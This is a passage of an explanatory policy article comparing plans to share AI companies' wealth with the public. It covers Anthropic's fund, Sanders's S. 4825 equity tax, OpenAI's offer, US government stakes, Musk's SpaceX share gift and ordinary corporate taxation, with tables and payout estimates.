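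The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and existing trustees choose new ones, as Zinner describes. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it promised that he would help the company respond to AI's effects on workers. His knowledge of economic shocks would help in running a fund for displaced workers. But the public doesn't elect the trustees and can't remove them.

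Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. This gives the board legal protection if it donates shares, but doesn't require it to donate any particular amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, and at a listed company they need at least $2 million of stock or 2% of the shares. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

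### Is a fifth of Anthropic committed?

Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will be "dedicated to the public good". Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that this figure includes the new fund, the founders' pledge to donate 80% of their wealth, and a programme in which the company matches shares that employees pledge to give away. About half of employees take part. Anthropic hasn't published how much each part contributes, but the share counts allow a rough check.

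The 5% stake implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares in June.

Fund: 5%

Founders: 80% × 1.7 billion ÷ 16.9 billion ≈ 8%

Left for staff pledges and the company's match: 20% − 5% − 8% = 7%, or about 1.2 billion shares

At the offer price, 1.2 billion shares were worth nearly $100 billion. If the company matched every pledged share with one of its own, staff would have had to pledge about 600 million shares, roughly a fifth of all their options and stock units. If half the staff took part, each would have had to pledge about two-fifths of an average holding. That is a lot but not implausible, since early employees hold far more than the average and may be more committed to the company's mission. The only published figure for the match is a $541 million expense in 2025, which can't be converted into a number of shares without knowing how the company valued them.

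The 20% is therefore believable, but only a quarter of it is in the new fund. The founders made a personal promise, and the employees choose which charities receive their shares. Many of these gifts may do a lot of good, perhaps more than a cheque to every American. But they aren't a benefit-sharing scheme, because donors decide who benefits and nobody else has a continuing claim.

### Sanders's claim to half

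U.S. Congress' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on June 18 as S. 4825, would require the largest AI companies to give the public a stake. They would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity in new shares, which would go into a public fund. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, halving each existing shareholder's stake. If Anthropic's value stayed at the offer price, the public's half would be worth about $760 billion, roughly eleven times as much as the company put in its own fund.

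The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A start-up worth $4 billion would owe nothing if its sales were $199 million, but would owe shares worth $2 billion if they reached $201 million. Google and other companies with large businesses outside AI would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

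Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could come from one party. They would vote the shares and place directors on each company's board. According to American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, these directors would have to pursue aims such as worker welfare and public safety even against the company's financial interests. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

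Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates the fund at $7 trillion and says it would pay 5% a year to the Treasury for direct payments "as well as other measures" such as health care and housing. The summary doesn't specify how much would go to direct payments, so Congress could end up deciding the split every year, as Alaska's legislature does.

AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to make its 5% yearly payment. Cameron (2026), not the Cameron who reported on Anthropic's listing, argues in the newsletter post *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the public could use the shares to influence the companies or to pay for benefits, but not both for long. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. It would still be the largest shareholder in most companies,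 so the public would lose some control but not all of it. Cameron also doubts the $7 trillion figure, because shares would fall once the government took half of each company and promised to slow its work. A 30% fall would cut the yearly payment by 30%.

The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who developed the tax Sanders based the bill on, expect it to survive in court. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* points to a 1929 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Companies would surely reply that paying a tax in shells is very different from handing over half a company, and that the government must pay for property it seizes. The bill faces a more immediate problem in Congress, where it is unlikely to pass under Republican control, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

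### Smaller stakes and a gift to children

OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in a 2026 paper on industrial policy. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in growth from AI. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered 5% of its equity to a national fund, on the understanding that other large AI companies would do the same. Cameron cites later reporting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately rejected the plan. Without a signed document, people outside the talks can't know how serious the offer was.

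The Trump administration favors government ownership of company shares but has not promised the public an income from them. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but none exists yet. Federal agencies have instead made 30 deals worth $27 billion, including a stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Any income goes to the government, with no specified use. Vice President JD Vance said in June that the White House would support extending the deals to AI companies. That month, Trump promised that "the public will become very rich", according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. By October, Trump was saying only that he might do it.

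In Britain, Byrne wants to expand an existing state investment fund into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. It would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private business. One such asset is a connection to the electricity grid, for which firms such as Microsoft have been offered dates as late as 2033. If the state offered faster connections in return for a share of the gains, it would be selling something rather than confiscating wealth. That makes the public's claim easier to defend than under Sanders's plan, but the fund could collect no more than British help is worth to each company, and the largest gains are in the share prices of American companies.

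Musk made his offer the day after Anthropic announced its fund. He advised Anthropic to give its shares directly to the public, then pledged one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, to "every kid in America" in 2027, a gift worth about $10.7 billion at the time. *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (Chapman, 2026) quotes him as saying it would be the first of many.

Five weeks later he doubled the pledge to two shares per child, worth about $18 billion in total (CNA, 2026, *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child*). That is about $250 for each of 73 million children. SpaceX will issue new shares to cover half of the pledge, so its other shareholders will help to pay for it (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share*). Musk will give the other half from his own shares after a ban on selling them ends in June 2027. His half is worth about $9 billion,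 or 1% of his fortune.

### Five tests

A promise is worth more if someone can enforce it, if the public has a say in how it works, and if the people who made it can't reverse it later. The table shows how the plans do on five tests.

| Plan | Legally binding? | Who decides on payments? | Who is eligible? | Could it be withdrawn? | Who votes the shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | No duty to pay anything out | Anthropic's board, for now | Nobody yet | Probably, while Anthropic owns the fund | Nobody |
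| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, under charity law | The foundation's board | Causes it chooses | Not easily | The foundation |
| OpenAI's 5% offer | No | Undecided | Every citizen, in its earlier proposal | Yes | Undecided |
| US government stakes | Yes, by contract | The administration | Nobody directly | Yes, by selling | Depends on the deal |
| Musk's gift | Not before delivery | Musk and SpaceX | American children | Yes, before delivery | Undecided |
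| Byrne's fund | No, only an idea | Undecided | Undecided | Not applicable yet | Undecided |
| Sanders's bill | Yes, if passed | Commission, Treasury and Congress | All Americans, but the cash amount is open | Yes, by a later Congress | The commission |

Musk's gift does best on eligibility, because parents can tell whether their child qualifies and roughly what the child will receive. It does poorly on almost everything else and excludes all adults, including the workers most likely to lose their jobs to AI. A child who owns two shares may also grow up to feel differently about taxing companies, as the investors in the English experiment did.

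Only Sanders's bill would give the public both votes and a legal claim to income, but Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law. A federal AI fund is unlikely to get the constitutional protection that the principal of Alaska's fund has, because amending the US Constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

The company pledges are much easier to start. Anthropic set up its fund in eight days, while S. 4825 had not become law after more than five months. But Anthropic's board, which was free to act that quickly, would be free to change course just as quickly.

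### What people would receive

The sums are easier to compare if we assume that every fund pays out 5% of its value each year, split equally among about 340 million Americans. Only Sanders has promised to do this.

| Fund | Value | Paid out each year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government's existing stakes | $27 billion | $1.4 billion | $4 |
| Anthropic's fund at the offer price | $70 billion | $3.5 billion | $10 |
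| OpenAI Foundation's stake in October 2025 | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | $19 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |

A yearly payment of $10 would be expensive to administer and would win little loyalty. Anthropic's fund makes more sense if it pays more to fewer people. For example, its $3.5 billion a year could pay $10,000 each to 350,000 workers who had lost their jobs. But Anthropic would then have to decide which workers had lost their jobs because of AI.

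Even a payment of $1,030 per person, slightly less than Alaska paid in 2026, would take half of every large AI company to fund. That suggests the shares are worth much less per person than the headlines imply. The main argument for a public stake must be that AI companies will become far more valuable than they are now. If so, the public should acquire its stake, by purchase or taxation, before their value rises.

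### Do pledges replace laws or lead to them?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz believe that companies make voluntary offers to avoid compulsory measures. They write that after Sanders announced his bill, Altman met him and agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not 50%, and that Altman and Trump soon indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals a form of corruption, in which companies give the government shares so that it will hold off on regulation. They expect the shares to carry no voting rights, and they warn that any later administration could cancel the contract.

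Zuckerman makes the related argument that a public fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it makes rules that hurt the company. If the fund owns 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cuts the company's value by a tenth costs the fund $5 billion.

With a 50% stake, the same rule would cost the public fund $50 billion, so this objection applies even more strongly to Sanders's bill. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who says the government can't neutrally regulate companies it owns shares in, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. Sanders tries to address this by requiring the fund's directors to put the public's interests first. But people who receive $1,030 a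 year from AI shares may start to want the share price to rise, and politicians would take that into account.

American Action Forum also objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business might compete less if one owner had directors on all their boards. For the same reason, US law usually bars one person from serving as a director of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same instructions.

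The opposite argument is that pledges set a minimum. A company that has said the public deserves 5% can't easily argue that the public deserves nothing, and its rivals have to explain why they offer less. Some evidence supports this. Sanders cites OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's call for national sovereign wealth funds "with stakes in AI" as support for his bill. Anthropic promised 5% three months after OpenAI reportedly offered the same percentage, and Musk followed Anthropic within a day. Samsung's union used the SK hynix deal in much the same way, although the union could threaten to strike and the American public has no comparable threat.

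A pledge could have both effects, easing pressure on legislators this year and becoming the starting point for negotiations in a later crisis. Nobody appears to have published a survey testing whether hearing about the pledges makes Americans more or less likely to support S. 4825.

### The case for ordinary taxes

Governments already have a claim on AI profits through corporate tax. The US Treasury collects 21% of a company's taxable profit without any shares, board seats or commission. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* that Senator Elizabeth Warren published a proposal to tax AI just before Sanders described his fund, and that she also wants the money to help people who lose their jobs.

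Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion in taxable profit. The Treasury takes $21 billion, leaving $79 billion. Under Sanders's bill, the public would own half of that, or $39.5 billion, bringing the public's total to $60.5 billion. Financially, the bill is like raising the tax rate on AI companies from 21% to 60.5%. It would probably poll much worse if described that way, although existing shareholders would lose about the same amount.

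Ordinary taxes have several advantages. They apply to every industry, so they have no cliff at $200 million in AI sales, and the government doesn't have to separate Google's AI business from its search engine. The public doesn't have to trust a commission with half of an industry. As Adam argued about windfall taxes, companies also plan better when they know the rate in advance.

Corporate income taxes also arrive late, since companies like Anthropic have made little profit so far. A tax paid in shares gives the public an immediate claim on expected profits, though the public can't spend that value until someone buys the shares. Companies can also shift taxable profits to other countries, but a shareholder in the parent company owns part of its profits wherever the company reports them. And Congress can lower a tax rate at any time, as it did in 2017 when it cut the corporate rate from 35%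 to 21%.

The choice may depend on whether a scheme needs to be visible to last. A higher corporate tax would be as hard to notice as the taxes on Anthropic employees' shares. That might matter less in a country like Norway, where people trust the government more.

### After the listing

Investors seem to have readily accepted Anthropic's pledge, buying nearly $120 billion of shares in the listing and the private sale a month after the company announced the fund. Kim Yong-beom's citizen dividend had a much worse reception in South Korea, but Anthropic had stated the size of its contribution and kept control of the shares.

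Rahm Emanuel's call for changes to the tax code suggests that politicians may be more interested in taxing the new fortunes than in owning the company. Musk doubled his offer to children six days after Anthropic's first day of trading, which may reflect competition between companies, though SpaceX had its own reasons to want good publicity. The listing was less than three weeks ago, so there has been little time for new bills or polls that could show a change in opinion.

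S. 4825 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders will then have to reintroduce it. Anthropic has promised to explain in the coming months how its fund will be governed, so legislators may have the details of a private scheme before they next consider a public one.
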